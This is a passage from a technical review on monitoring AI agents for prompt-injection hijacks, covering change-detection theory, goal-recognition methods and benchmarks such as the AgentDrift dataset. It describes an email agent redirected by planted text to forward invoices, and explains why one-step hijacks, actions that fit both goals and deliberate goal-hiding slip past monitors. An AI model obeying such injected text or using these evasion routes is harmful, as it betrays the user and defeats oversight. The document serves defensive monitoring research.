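Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a series of random numbers whose average rises after the 500th. The rise is a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would be faster, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112.

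Gary Lorden worked out the trade-off in 1971. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, state the result as follows. If the monitor must go at least $\gamma$ actions between false alarms on average, a threshold of $h = \log\gamma$ is enough. The average delay after a change, in the worst case, is then roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{h}{I} = \frac{\log \gamma}{I}$$

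where $I$ is the information per hijacked action, meaning the average log likelihood ratio when the agent is working for the attacker. The worst case covers both the moment of the change and the actions before it. Lorden proved that no method can do substantially better when $\gamma$ is large, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

The time between false alarms grows at least as fast as $e^h$, while the delay grows only in proportion to $h$. With 2 nats per hijacked action, the approximation gives:

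| Actions between false alarms | Threshold $h$ | Hijacked actions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

Two nats is a plausible figure for a blatant attack. For example, an agent might choose between continuing with its task and forwarding the invoices. If it forwards them with probability 0.5 under the attacker's goal and 0.002 under the user's, each choice made under the attacker's goal gives about 2.4 nats of evidence on average.

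So cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 delays detection by only two or three actions, which matters little in an attack that lasts fifty steps. But a monitor that allows one false alarm per 10,000 actions needs about five hijacked actions to detect the change, and many hijacks are shorter than that. In the invoice example, the forwarding is a single action that adds 5.5 nats of evidence, which is below the threshold of 9.2. If the remaining steps fit both goals equally well, the total never reaches the threshold.

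The formula also assumes that evidence keeps accumulating. Lorden's result covers independent observations, and an agent's actions aren't independent. Suppose the email tool sent one invoice per call. If the calls were independent, two with a likelihood ratio of 250 each would add up to 11 nats, enough for an alarm. But an honest agent that has sent one invoice to an outside bookkeeper will almost certainly send the others too, so the second call is likely under either goal. The correct likelihood ratio for each action takes the earlier actions into account, so the second call adds almost no evidence.

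Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent observations in 1998. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that the delay is still $\log\gamma/I$ if the average evidence per observation after the change settles at a positive number $I$. A hijack with one revealing act followed by ordinary work does not meet this condition.

### When only one or two actions count

Under Lorden's measure, a late alarm is better than none, but the user may see little difference between the two if the invoices have already left the mailbox. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, analyse a stricter version of the problem, in which an alarm counts as a success only if it comes within a fixed number of observations after the change.

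If only the first observation counts, the best rule is to judge each observation by itself and ignore the past. This is the Shewhart test, which is older than CUSUM. If two observations count, the best rule uses the last two likelihood ratios and forgets everything earlier:

$$L_t + L_{t-1}L_t$$

The first term covers the case where the goal has just changed, and the second covers the case where it changed one step earlier. For example, an agent might register an unfamiliar payee and then send money to it, each with a likelihood ratio of 20. A test that scores each action separately reaches only 20, while the two-action score reaches 420. Tajer and Heydari prove that a fixed threshold of 400 on this score would give an average of at least 400 actions between false alarms. The exactly optimal threshold varies with the recent evidence.

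Their simulations show how much a short window costs. In one, the change shifts the average of the observations by one standard deviation, which provides 0.5 nats per observation, and the alarm has to come within two observations. The figures are success rates for the least favourable of the times at which they let the change begin:

| Method | One false alarm per 20 observations | One false alarm per 100 observations |
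|---|---|---|
| Optimal two-observation rule | 46% | 19% |
| Single-observation test | 45% | 18% |
| CUSUM | 43% | 10% |

Even the best rule misses four changes in five at the lower false-alarm rate. CUSUM does worse because it is designed to accumulate evidence with no time limit. In a second simulation, no observation could have a likelihood ratio above 5, so two observations could raise CUSUM's total from zero to at most 3.2. With a threshold above 3.2, CUSUM could not react in time to a change that began when its total was zero.

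Tajer and Heydari also prove that if the window is longer than $\log\gamma/I$ by some fixed percentage, detection becomes nearly certain as false alarms become rarer. In their simulations with shorter windows, the chance of detection fell as they allowed fewer false alarms. For the email agent, with one false alarm per 10,000 actions and 2 nats per action, the threshold window length is again about 4.6 actions.

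When a hijack lasts for only one action, a monitor can't accumulate evidence over time, so detection depends on how rarely an honest agent would take the same action. If an honest agent forwards messages to an outside address in one of every 500 choices, a monitor that flags all such forwarding will raise false alarms at that rate. To lower the rate to one in 10,000, the monitor needs a more specific description of the action, such as "forwards invoices to an address the user has never written to".

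### When nobody knows what the attacker wants

The likelihood ratio requires a model of the agent's behaviour before the change and another of its behaviour after it. Tartakovsky and colleagues note that in practice the first is often known and the second rarely is. If the observer can at least list the possible behaviours after the change, the two standard solutions are to use the one that best fits the recent observations or to average over all of them.

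When the attacker's goal is unknown, averaging over fifty equally likely goals lowers the log-likelihood ratio by at most $\log 50$, or 3.9 nats. In a long hijack where each action adds 2 nats of evidence, this delays detection by only about two actions. In a one-action hijack, the same uncertainty can ruin detection by cutting the likelihood ratio of the forwarding from 250 to about 6, as in the earlier example.

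Identifying the attacker's goal takes more evidence than detecting the change. In Lai's 2000 procedure, the leading explanation has to beat both "no change" and the second-best explanation by the full threshold. Two attackers who both want the invoices, one for fraud and one for industrial espionage, might cause the agent to take the same actions. The monitor could then detect the theft without establishing the motive, which would be good enough for most users.

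If the attacker's goal is not on any list, the observer can only test whether the agent has departed from the user's goal. Honest agents often take actions that are improbable under that goal, so improbability alone is not a good reason to flag one. An agent that opens one of 500 similar files takes an action with a probability of 0.002, the same as forwarding the invoices, but opening that file is not suspicious because the other 499 were just as improbable. Forwarding the invoices is suspicious only because some other goal would make it much more likely, so even to test for a departure, the observer needs at least a rough idea of what one looks like.

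One such idea, from planning research, is that an agent with a different goal will stop making progress towards the original one. In *A Plan Optimality Monitoring Approach to Detect Commitment Abandonment*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi apply this idea to agents that have promised to achieve something for another agent. Their program tracks progress towards a single goal and needs no list of alternative goals. It marks an action as sub-optimal if the action is not among those that lead to the nearest landmarks and also increases the estimated distance to the goal. For example, a delivery truck that should collect a box might drive somewhere else.

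The program needs a domain model and a complete record of the actions. Pereira and colleagues report that it detected abandonment in nearly all cases across several planning domains. They also list innocent reasons for sub-optimal steps, such as indecision between two plans, a poor planner or pursuing several goals at once. The two agents therefore agree beforehand on how much inefficiency is acceptable.

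This rule would not flag the invoice agent's theft. After the agent has opened two invoices, it is five steps from finishing, with four more to open and a summary to write. After it forwards the messages, it is still five steps away. The forwarding wastes a step but undoes no progress, so the rule's second condition is not met. If the planted text instead told the agent to delete the unread invoices, the summary would become impossible. A program that knew deleted messages cannot be recovered could then infer that the agent had given up the goal.

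Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, look for missing actions instead of wasted ones. Their recogniser tracks the actions that each unfinished plan has made possible. If the agent is still following a plan, one of these actions should soon appear. If each action had an even chance of belonging to the plan, the probability of seeing five in a row that didn't would be about 3%, and the recogniser could treat the plan as abandoned. Detecting abandonment is useful in practice because, according to the patent text *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*, a system that never closes old plans accumulates plans that the agent has no intention of finishing.

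Both approaches are meant to detect an agent giving up its original goal. They would suit an attack that diverts the agent completely, so that the user never gets a summary. But a silent hijack adds a goal while keeping the old one, so the agent's progress towards the summary looks almost normal.

An agent can also depart from its plan without changing its goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Such an agent can run into a dead end and backtrack while its goal stays the same. The paper's program inferred goals accurately even from runs that failed, and did better than a standard Bayesian method. An observer of AI agents also needs to allow for backtracking, because a coding agent that tries three fixes and reverts two is behaving normally.

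The device model of Orseau and colleagues covers malfunctions. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device model scored 18.0 nats and the goal-based model 37.5, so simple reaction explained the movement much better than pursuit of a goal. An AI agent that repeats the same failing call fifty times has also departed from an efficient plan. A monitor that could compare a hijack with a simple malfunction as explanations would have less reason to suspect an attacker.

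### Actions that fit both goals

Even an observer who knows both goals exactly can't learn which one the agent is pursuing from an action that is equally probable under each. The information per action $I$ is zero only if the two goals produce the same behaviour. The delay formula then divides by zero, and no amount of data will reveal the switch. If $I$ is small, for example 0.01 nats, reaching a threshold of 9.2 takes about 920 actions.

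In 2014, Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced a measure of this problem called worst-case distinctiveness. It is the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal plan before an observer can tell which goal it is pursuing. If two rooms share a corridor ten steps long, the measure is 10. In the invoice example it is 7, because an agent with either goal can start by searching the inbox and opening all six messages. Only the eighth step, which is either the summary or the forwarding, has to differ.

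The measure depends on the environment and the list of goals, and it applies to every recognition method. It does not capture how much harm the first revealing step does. Someone at the end of the corridor has not yet entered either room, so the observer has time to react. The email agent, however, reveals the attacker's goal only by sending the invoices, so an observer who reads the completed trajectory will be too late, however good the inference. A monitor that sees the proposed call before the program runs it can still block the theft.

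An attack that only replaces the accountant's address with another doesn't change a log of tool names. Even if the log includes the recipient, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 when the observer knows nothing about either address.

### Several goals at once

The invoice agent serves both the user and the attacker, so a recogniser that must choose one of them will be partly wrong. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) built a recogniser that can account for an agent pursuing several plans at once and switching between them. Their example is a computer intruder with a small library of plans. To steal data, the intruder scans the system, breaks in, gains administrator rights, copies the data and deletes the logs. To vandalise a website, the intruder scans the system, breaks in, changes a page and deletes the logs.

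If the observer sees the intruder gain administrator rights and then change a web page, no single plan in the library explains both actions. Geib and Goldman therefore infer that the intruder is very probably pursuing two plans. Kautz's program, which selects the fewest plans that explain the actions, would reach the same conclusion. The two approaches can differ when a single far-fetched plan, such as "send the invoices to the accountant", could explain everything. Kautz's program would select that plan, whereas a probabilistic recogniser can compare it with two ordinary plans and select the pair if it is more likely.

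This flexibility requires more computation, because the number of combinations roughly doubles with every goal on the list. Ten possible goals have 1,023 combinations. A monitor for AI agents can avoid most of this work, since the user's goal is already known to be one of the agent's goals and the monitor only has to check for another.

Geib and Goldman also dropped the assumption that the observer sees every action. Suppose the observer sees only a break-in and later finds that the logs are gone. The intruder must have scanned the system before breaking in and must have deleted the logs, though the observer saw neither action. If the intruder took at most three unseen actions in total, nine sequences fit the evidence. Theft and vandalism are equally likely, and a combination of plans is much less likely.

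An AI agent's trajectory normally includes every tool call, but it can still omit actions. One call can run a script that does a hundred things, and the record may contain only the script's name. The observer then has to infer the actions from their effects, such as a new file or a message in the outbox. Geib and Goldman assumed that the reports they received were true and in the right order, but warned that this assumption is questionable when the agent is hostile. An agent that knows it is being watched can also choose actions that fit several goals, and none of the calculations above account for that.

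### Behaviour that fits more than one explanation

There is a more general argument that nobody can infer a goal from behaviour alone. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function (the score it tries to maximise) from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that more than one reward function always fits. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

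Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem gets worse if the agent may be irrational. The same behaviour fits an agent that pursues a reward competently and an agent that has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst action. They proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule out contrived ones, since some absurd combinations of goal and planner are about as simple as the sensible one.

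The invoice example is a milder case of this ambiguity, because the forwarding could come from a competent agent working for the attacker or a careless one working for the user.

This argument is a serious objection to reading an agent's values from a single run. It is weaker against a monitor, because the monitor's operator can measure how careless the agent is by running it on thousands of tasks with no attack in them and counting how often it forwards messages to strangers. That count directly estimates the probability of such forwarding under the user's goal, with no theory of the agent's rewards or rationality. It also doesn't matter if several reward functions fit the counts, as long as they predict the same behaviour in the situations the agent will meet.

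Measuring rare actions takes many runs, however. To be 95% confident that an honest agent forwards messages to strangers less than once in 10,000 choices, the operator needs about 30,000 honest choices with no such case. The tasks would also have to resemble the users' real ones, since an agent that never emails strangers in the test set may have good reason to do so when working for a recruiter.

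### Making the goals diverge

An observer who can act as well as watch has more ways to identify an agent's goal. *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) describes how a program could choose among them. In its example, a fugitive may be heading for the airport, the train station or the bus station, and the police have one roadblock and a drone. The police send the drone to the zoo, which is on the best route to the airport but not on any best route to either station, so finding the fugitive there would rule out both stations.

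Shvo and McIlraith distinguish between refuting a goal and failing to confirm it. A test refutes a goal if no plan for that goal could produce the test's result. For example, a test can refute the goal of a fugitive reaching the airport by showing that every road there is closed. A goal goes unconfirmed if no *optimal* plan for it fits the result. Removing unconfirmed goals narrows the candidates faster, but it can remove the right goal if the fugitive takes a detour. The observer may also change the world to gather information, for example by moving a drone, but it must not determine the outcome itself by flying the fugitive to the airport.

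For an email agent, the easiest test is to look up the recipient in the user's contacts. Suppose 2% of the outside addresses an honest agent forwards to are missing from the contacts, compared with 98% of attackers' addresses. If the recipient's address is missing, the likelihood ratio is 49, which adds 3.9 nats to the 5.5 from the forwarding itself. The total is 9.4, just above the threshold of 9.2. The lookup provides about as much evidence as two further hijacked actions would, and the monitor can perform it before the message goes out. Asking the user whether the address is correct would usually be more informative, but users will tolerate only so many questions.

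The other option is to change the environment before the agent starts. Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed their measure for this purpose and looked for changes that reduce it. In the corridor example, a barrier down the middle would force people to choose a side at the entrance, so the observer would know their destination ten steps earlier. Shvo and McIlraith cite later work by Keren and colleagues on placing sensors and on giving the agent information that makes its goal easier to recognise.

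A developer could do something similar with an agent's tools. If sending to a known contact and sending to a new address were separate tools, even a log of tool names would show the difference. The program could also require the agent to declare all its recipients before it opens any message. The agent has not yet read the planted sentence, so the declaration reflects only the user's request, and the first attempt to write to any other address stands out. This works for "summarise my invoices and send the summary to my accountant", but not for "reply to everyone who asks for a quote", because the agent can't know those recipients until it has read the emails.

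## Tests of goal recognition in planning puzzles and with human observers

Researchers have mostly tested goal recognition in small artificial worlds, such as mazes and block-stacking puzzles, where they write the list of candidate goals themselves. Some studies compare a program's answers with the judgements of people who watch the same agent, and others with the goal that the experimenter gave the agent.

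### People watching a dot in a maze

Baker and colleagues showed volunteers short animations of a dot crossing a 17-by-9 grid. They told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and in some animations it had a gap. Each animation paused partway through, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. In the first experiment, 16 people rated 99 animations.

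The researchers then compared the ratings with four models. Three were versions of inverse planning. One assumed a fixed goal, another let the goal change with some probability after every action, and another let the agent visit one intermediate place (a subgoal) on the way to its goal. The fourth was a simple rule that looked only at the last move and guessed the goal it pointed towards. The table gives each model's correlation with human judgement in three experiments, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

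| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal in hindsight | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Most clips in the first experiment did not distinguish the models. Those that did showed a dot going around a wall instead of through a gap in it, which makes sense on the way to A but is a detour on the way to B. By the tenth step, the dot's latest moves fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely because the dot had not gone through the gap, while the last-move rule gave the two about equal probability. If the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability, because all the earlier steps counted against B. Only the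 changing-goal model matched people both before and after the turn.

The fixed-goal model fitted best at $\beta = 0.5$, and the changing-goal model at $\beta = 2.0$. Because the fixed-goal model could not represent a change of goal, it could account for a sudden turn only as erratic behaviour. A monitor with the same limitation would tend to misclassify a hijacked agent as a careless one.

In the second experiment, another 16 volunteers saw a complete path and judged which goal the dot was pursuing at an earlier point. An investigator who reads a finished trajectory has a similar task. The fixed-goal and subgoal models must give the same answer for every point on a path, so they matched people's judgments poorly. The changing-goal model could assign one goal to the early steps and another to the later ones.

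The switching probability that best fitted people's judgements was 0.25 per action in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, where Baker and colleagues suspect that the task encouraged people to infer changes. Both values are far too high for a monitor. At 0.25, the monitor's estimated probability of a hijack would be at least 25% before the next action. If an honest agent then forwarded invoices to the firm's outside bookkeeper, an action with a likelihood ratio of 25 in the earlier example, that probability would rise to at least 89%.

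The third experiment showed where the changing-goal model fails. In it, 23 volunteers watched an agent reach its goal one or more times, sometimes passing through the same out-of-the-way square from different starting points. They then predicted its path from a new start. When the detour was large and kept recurring, people concluded that the agent meant to visit that square. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more of them. A monitor could make the same mistake by reporting a hijack every month when an agent copies invoices to a bookkeeper, as its user wants.

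Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the dots' paths, without using the human ratings. In all three experiments, the model that best explained the paths also best matched the ratings. So a program could choose between "the goal changed" and "the goal has a subgoal" by checking which explains a set of runs better.

These correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. In the first two experiments, the researchers generated each path by picking one destination and one route to it, so any change of goal that people inferred was not real. The experiments show that a changing-goal model's inferences about a sudden turn are much like people's, but not how often the model or people would correctly identify a real switch.

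### The standard benchmark

Planning researchers score goal recognisers on problems where the true goal is known. Most use the problems that Ramírez and Geffner published or a later collection by Pereira and Meneguzzi, which covers 15 planning domains. To create a problem, researchers run a planner on the true goal and keep a random 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the plan's actions. The recogniser must then pick the true goal from a list of candidates. In some versions, false actions replace a share of the real ones.

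Because the deletions are random, the remaining 10% can come from any part of the plan, including the end. The low levels test how well a recogniser works when the record has gaps. They are a weaker test of early detection, where a monitor sees every action so far and none of the later ones.

Another weakness is that similar planners produced all the plans. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* describes a test with five different plans for each goal. In one example, with half the actions visible, the landmark method recognised the goal from only one of the five plans. Across the whole set, again with half the actions visible, 90% of the goals it named were correct if success on one plan was enough to count, and 54% if it had to succeed on all five. With every action visible, the figures were 95% and 93%.

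Part of that drop comes from requiring success on all five plans, since a recogniser with an independent 88% chance of success on each would get all five right only 53% of the time. The result still matters for AI agents because they can reach the same goal in many ways, and a recogniser that works for one route may fail for another.

### Language models as recognisers

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models with the landmark method on benchmark problems. The landmark method counts the necessary steps that an agent has completed towards each goal. "Zero-shot" means that the models received no worked examples or extra training. Each model had to give every candidate goal a probability, name the most likely goal, or goals if there was a tie, and then explain its answer.

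The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's frontier model at the time), GPT-OSS-20B (a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights) and Qwen 3.5-9B (a small downloadable model from Alibaba). The problems came from four domains:

| Domain | Candidate goals, average | Actions in a full plan, average |
|---|---|---|
| Campus, short everyday routines | 2 | 5 |
| Blocks World, stacking lettered blocks | 20 | 15 |
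| Driverlog, deliveries by truck | 7 | 22 |
| Dock-Worker Robots, moving containers | 7 | 52 |

The tests included 429 problems at each level from 10% to 70% of the plan, and 163 with the full plan. More than half came from Blocks World, so the overall averages depend heavily on that domain.

An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among the goals that the model named. The results for all four domains, with 10% and then 100% of the actions visible, were:

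| Recogniser | Accuracy | Goals named per problem | Share of named goals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% → 99% | 1.3 → 1.2 | 39% → 89% |
| GPT-OSS | 67% → 97% | 4.9 → 1.3 | 28% → 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% → 79% | 4.6 → 1.3 | 15% → 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% → 45% | 4.1 → 1.8 | 16% → 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3% → 25% | 0.1 → 0.3 | 3% → 24% |

At 10%, GPT-OSS returned about five goals and the landmark method about one, so GPT-OSS's much higher accuracy overstates its advantage. A recogniser that returned every candidate would be perfectly accurate but useless. Similarly, a monitor that reports "the user's task or one of four other things" gives the operator little reason to block an action.

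In Blocks World at 10%, GPT-4o and the landmark method were both right about 44% of the time, but the landmark method beat random guessing by more. GPT-4o named an average of 5.3 of about 20 goals, so random picks would have included the right one about 26% of the time. The landmark method named 1.3, which lowers that chance to about 6%. In the Campus domain, GPT-4o had perfect accuracy at every level, which Gusmão and colleagues take as a sign that general knowledge is enough for easy problems. But at 10% it named an average of 1.9 of the 2 candidates, so random picks would have included the right one about 95% of the time.

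Results were worst in Dock-Worker Robots, the hardest domain. Given complete plans of about 52 actions, GPT-4o named an average of 1.9 of about 7 possible goals and was right 25% of the time, roughly the same as random picks. On the same problems, GPT-5.4 reached 54%, and GPT-OSS and the landmark method both reached 93%.

Surprisingly, the small GPT-OSS clearly beat GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that it generated more text, roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The researchers asked for scores before explanations so that the written reasoning could not influence the scores. But GPT-OSS probably did most of its reasoning before it wrote the answer, so the comparison may partly measure how much reasoning each model did. Length alone was not enough, since Qwen used even more tokens and mostly failed.

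Gusmão and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's flat accuracy to its reliance on priors: it chose goals that seemed plausible from general knowledge and did not revise them as evidence accumulated. That is probably too harsh for Blocks World. After seeing 10% of the plan there, GPT-4o named 5.3 goals on average and was right 44% of the time. With the full plan, it named only 2.0 and was right 41% of the time, so seeing every action helped it narrow the list. At the levels in between, however, its accuracy fell to between 30% and 34%.

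The models were also overconfident when they had little evidence. After seeing only that the agent had picked up block O, GPT-4o chose a single arrangement, although several others fitted just as well. In another problem, with 30% of the actions visible, GPT-5.4 narrowed the candidates to four, including the right one, and then committed to a wrong one. The models also tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first. This position bias could affect the answer when a monitor asks a model to choose between the user's task and several alternatives. A developer could check for it by shuffling the list and asking again.

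Some errors came from mistakes about the facts of the puzzle. GPT-5.4 got the final order of a ten-block stack wrong even though every action was visible. GPT-4o's explanation for one set of scores was that no candidate goal mentioned block D, but several did. The models wrote these explanations after the scores, so the explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

The prompt caused some of the trouble because it did not mention that actions might be missing. A plan with gaps seems to break the rules of the domain, for example when the agent stacks a block it never picked up. In one such case GPT-OSS gave all the goals the same score, and Qwen sometimes labeled the sequence impossible and stopped. In many other cases Qwen returned nothing, so it named fewer than one goal on average. These failures matter less when an AI agent's trajectory is complete.

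Developers have released stronger models since the study, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The landmark method took about three seconds to answer on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4o took 10 and GPT-5.4 took 16. A newer model would have to be considerably more accurate to justify the wait, at least where someone has already written a domain model.

### Guessing again after every action

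A monitor that has to stop a harmful action must identify the agent's goal while the agent is still working. In *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*, Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025) define online recognition as a task in which the program sees every action in order and guesses the goal again after each one, without knowing whether the plan is about to end. They want the program to settle on the right goal early and answer quickly, because the agent keeps acting while the program computes.

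In a small example with four blocks, A to D, block A starts on top of C. The agent wants either B on A and D on C, or D on A and B on C. It takes A off C, puts it on the table, picks up B, stacks B on A, picks up D and stacks D on C. The first three actions fit both goals equally well, and only the fourth distinguishes them. Even a perfect recogniser would have to guess for half the plan, so if it named a goal after each action, it would be right 75% of the time on average.

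Serina, Chiari and colleagues, in *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems*, tested two programs on 350 problems in each of four domains. The programs ranked the possible goals after each action. An online version of the landmark method put the right goal first 43.6% of the time, and CLERNet, a neural network from their 2025 paper, did so 50.3% of the time. Both programs found the right goal a little over halfway through the plan and usually stayed with it. An email agent could easily have sent the invoices by then.

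They also tested what happens when an intruder falsifies the record by adding, removing or replacing actions. With a 10% to 20% chance of tampering after each action, the worst type of tampering lowered the scores to 36.5% and 44.7%. Scores fell much further when agents chose their own actions to hide their goals. Against the more effective of two such strategies, the landmark program's guess after each action was right only 11.1% of the time, and CLERNet's 18.6%.

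As a partial defence, the researchers added the number of actions so far to the estimated number still needed for each goal. A goal's total stays level while the agent heads straight for it, rises by one with a wasted step, and rises by two with a step in the wrong direction. If the total has been rising, the program lowers that goal's score, halving it when the rise is one per action. This raised the landmark program's score against the more effective strategy from 11.1% to 16.1%, but CLERNet's only from 18.6% to 19.6%.

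In the invoice example, forwarding the messages adds one to the total for the user's goal, and the total then stays level again. The defence would at most briefly halve that goal's score, and it would do the same if an honest agent opened a message twice.

### Learning instead of planning

CLERNet doesn't need a planner while it is observing an agent. The researchers train a separate network for each domain on example plans, labelling each action with the parts of the goal it helps to achieve, either directly or by making a later action possible. In the example with four blocks, picking up B gets the label "B on A". After each new action, the network scores every fact that could be part of a goal, and the program selects the candidate goal that best fits the accumulated scores. Forwarding the invoices doesn't contribute to a summary, so this labelling would separate it from the user's task.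 But the network can only score facts that the designers included as possible parts of a goal, and "a stranger has the invoices" might not be among them.

In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi let a program learn by trial and error how useful each action is for each goal. The program builds one table of values per goal, like those used in inverse planning, but nobody has to write a domain model. To recognise a goal, it checks which table best fits the observed actions.

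They compared the learned method with Ramírez and Geffner's planner method on problems with four candidate goals. In their block-stacking domain, with 10% of the actions visible, the goals the planner method named included the right one in nine of ten problems, but only a quarter of all the goals it named were correct. One version of the learned method included the right goal in eight of ten problems, and 80% of the goals it named were correct.

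The same version did much worse when the agent took a short detour. With half the actions visible, its correct answers fell from ten to five after the researchers inserted two pointless actions and the steps needed to recover from them. Another version, which adds up the values of the observed actions, fell from ten to nine. Each setting had only ten problems, so small differences mean little. The approach also requires a new table for each goal.

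Agents also have habits that planning models would not predict. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a model of behaviour for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which can include inefficient or systematically biased behaviour. In controlled settings with a fixed list of goals, it recognised goals from such behaviour better than standard methods based on reinforcement learning. To build a hijack monitor this way, an operator could easily record honest runs, but would have few or no demonstrations of an agent working for an unknown attacker.

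### Changes of plan and changes of goal

The puzzles in these benchmarks give the agent one goal throughout. Research on robots that help people has begun to address changing goals. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a helper that watches another agent in a grid of locked doors. In the paper's example, the helper initially assigns equal probability to two goals, then about 80% to the right one after the agent takes a few steps. It then unlocks a door in advance, which shortens the agent's path from 17 steps to 11.

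When a door opens, the agent may choose a new route, so the helper restarts its comparison of routes but keeps its current probabilities for the goals. A monitor for AI agents could do the same after a tool fails, to avoid mistaking a workaround for a new goal. Shen and colleagues assume, however, that the goal never changes.

In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) study robots whose human partners change goals mid-task. They note that earlier methods often assumed fixed goals. The human partners change their own goals, whereas in a hijack a third party changes the agent's goal.

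The closest thing to an attacker in these tests is the intruder who falsifies the record. In the invoice example, by contrast, the record is accurate, but the agent has started to work for someone else. High benchmark scores show that the inference works when the observer has a correct domain model, most of the actions and a list of goals that includes the true one. The benchmarks contain no agents that an adversary has redirected, so they give no error rate for such agents.

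## Tests on recorded agent runs with every step labelled

To measure how often a detector catches a hijacked agent, researchers need recorded runs in which they know which steps served the attacker. AgentDrift, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain released in September 2026, has 12,536 such runs, totalling 71,024 steps. Every step has one of four labels: benign, injection point, hijacked, or failed injection (the agent read a planted instruction and refused it). The agents handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records.

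Pinjari and Saint-Germain had a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, write each run in one go, including the agent's thoughts, tool calls, tool results and labels, so no agent did the work described. Their instructions fixed the order of the labels in advance, and a program discarded any run that used a tool the agent didn't have. In a manual audit of 1,200 runs, the labels were correct 99.6% of the time.

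### Three kinds of hijack and two kinds of decoy

| Kind of run | Number | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 3,136 | Benign steps, injection point, then only hijacked steps |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | Benign steps, injection point, one or two hijacked steps, then recovery |
| Delayed execution | 900 | Benign steps, injection point, more benign steps, one hijacked step, benign steps |
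| Resisted attack | 1,500 | Benign steps, failed injection, benign steps |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Benign steps only, some with suspicious-looking content |
| Benign | 4,000 | Benign steps only |

Attacked runs contain 2.2 hijacked steps on average, and at least 38% of them contain only one. A monitor that raises an alarm only after four or five hijacked steps would miss most of these attacks.

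The agent in the invoice example forwards the messages immediately and then goes back to work, so its steps would be labelled in the same order as those of a partial hijack. But AgentDrift's partially hijacked agents notice their mistake and explain in their reasoning what was wrong. An agent that goes back to work without noticing its mistake is closer to delayed execution, the rarest pattern in the collection.

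The resisted attacks and hard negatives are included to expose detectors that react to alarming words. A hard negative might contain a genuine invoice that the agent has to pay, or a real request from the IT department to change a password. Pinjari and Saint-Germain searched all the runs for 26 suspicious terms, such as "security notice" and "transfer". At least one term appeared in 97% of hard negatives and 95% of resisted attacks, but in only 71% of successful attacks and 24% of ordinary benign runs.

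They also trained a deliberately crude detector to test how well simple clues work. It used six numbers per run, including counts of steps, suspicious terms and recipients outside the user's contacts and organisation. It caught 88% of full hijacks but only 8% of partial hijacks and 23% of delayed ones. In a full hijack the agent usually sends something to an outside address at some point, whereas a run with one bad step among several normal ones often doesn't include this. The detector also flagged 19% of resisted attacks, compared with 11% of benign runs, because the planted text stays in the record even when the agent refuses it.

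### A language model judge that failed

Pinjari and Saint-Germain then used the same Llama model to review every run against a checklist and mark it good or bad. It marked 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives as bad. Its usual explanation was that they contained suspicious content that the labels should have marked, which is the mistake the hard negatives are meant to expose. It also marked 96% of the full hijacks as bad, often on the grounds that the labels were in the wrong order, although a program had confirmed the order in every run.

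The checker was a single older model reviewing data it had written itself, and the checklist mixed questions about the labels with questions about how convincing the attack was. Some of the objections may have been valid. In one hard negative, the user asks for a project summary, and the agent's email to colleagues also tells them to transfer $5,000 to a vendor. The step is labelled benign because the recipients are colleagues, but a careful human reader might also question the transfer instruction.

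A newer model with a narrower question did better. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 with AlignmentCheck, a prompt that Meta released for monitoring agents. The prompt has the model judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, given the user's request and the tool calls but no tool results. On the paper's AgentDrift test set, the model flagged 87% of the attacked runs and 31% of the benign runs and hard negatives. That false-flag rate is far lower than the Llama judge's rate on hard negatives, but still too high for an operator who has to investigate each flag.

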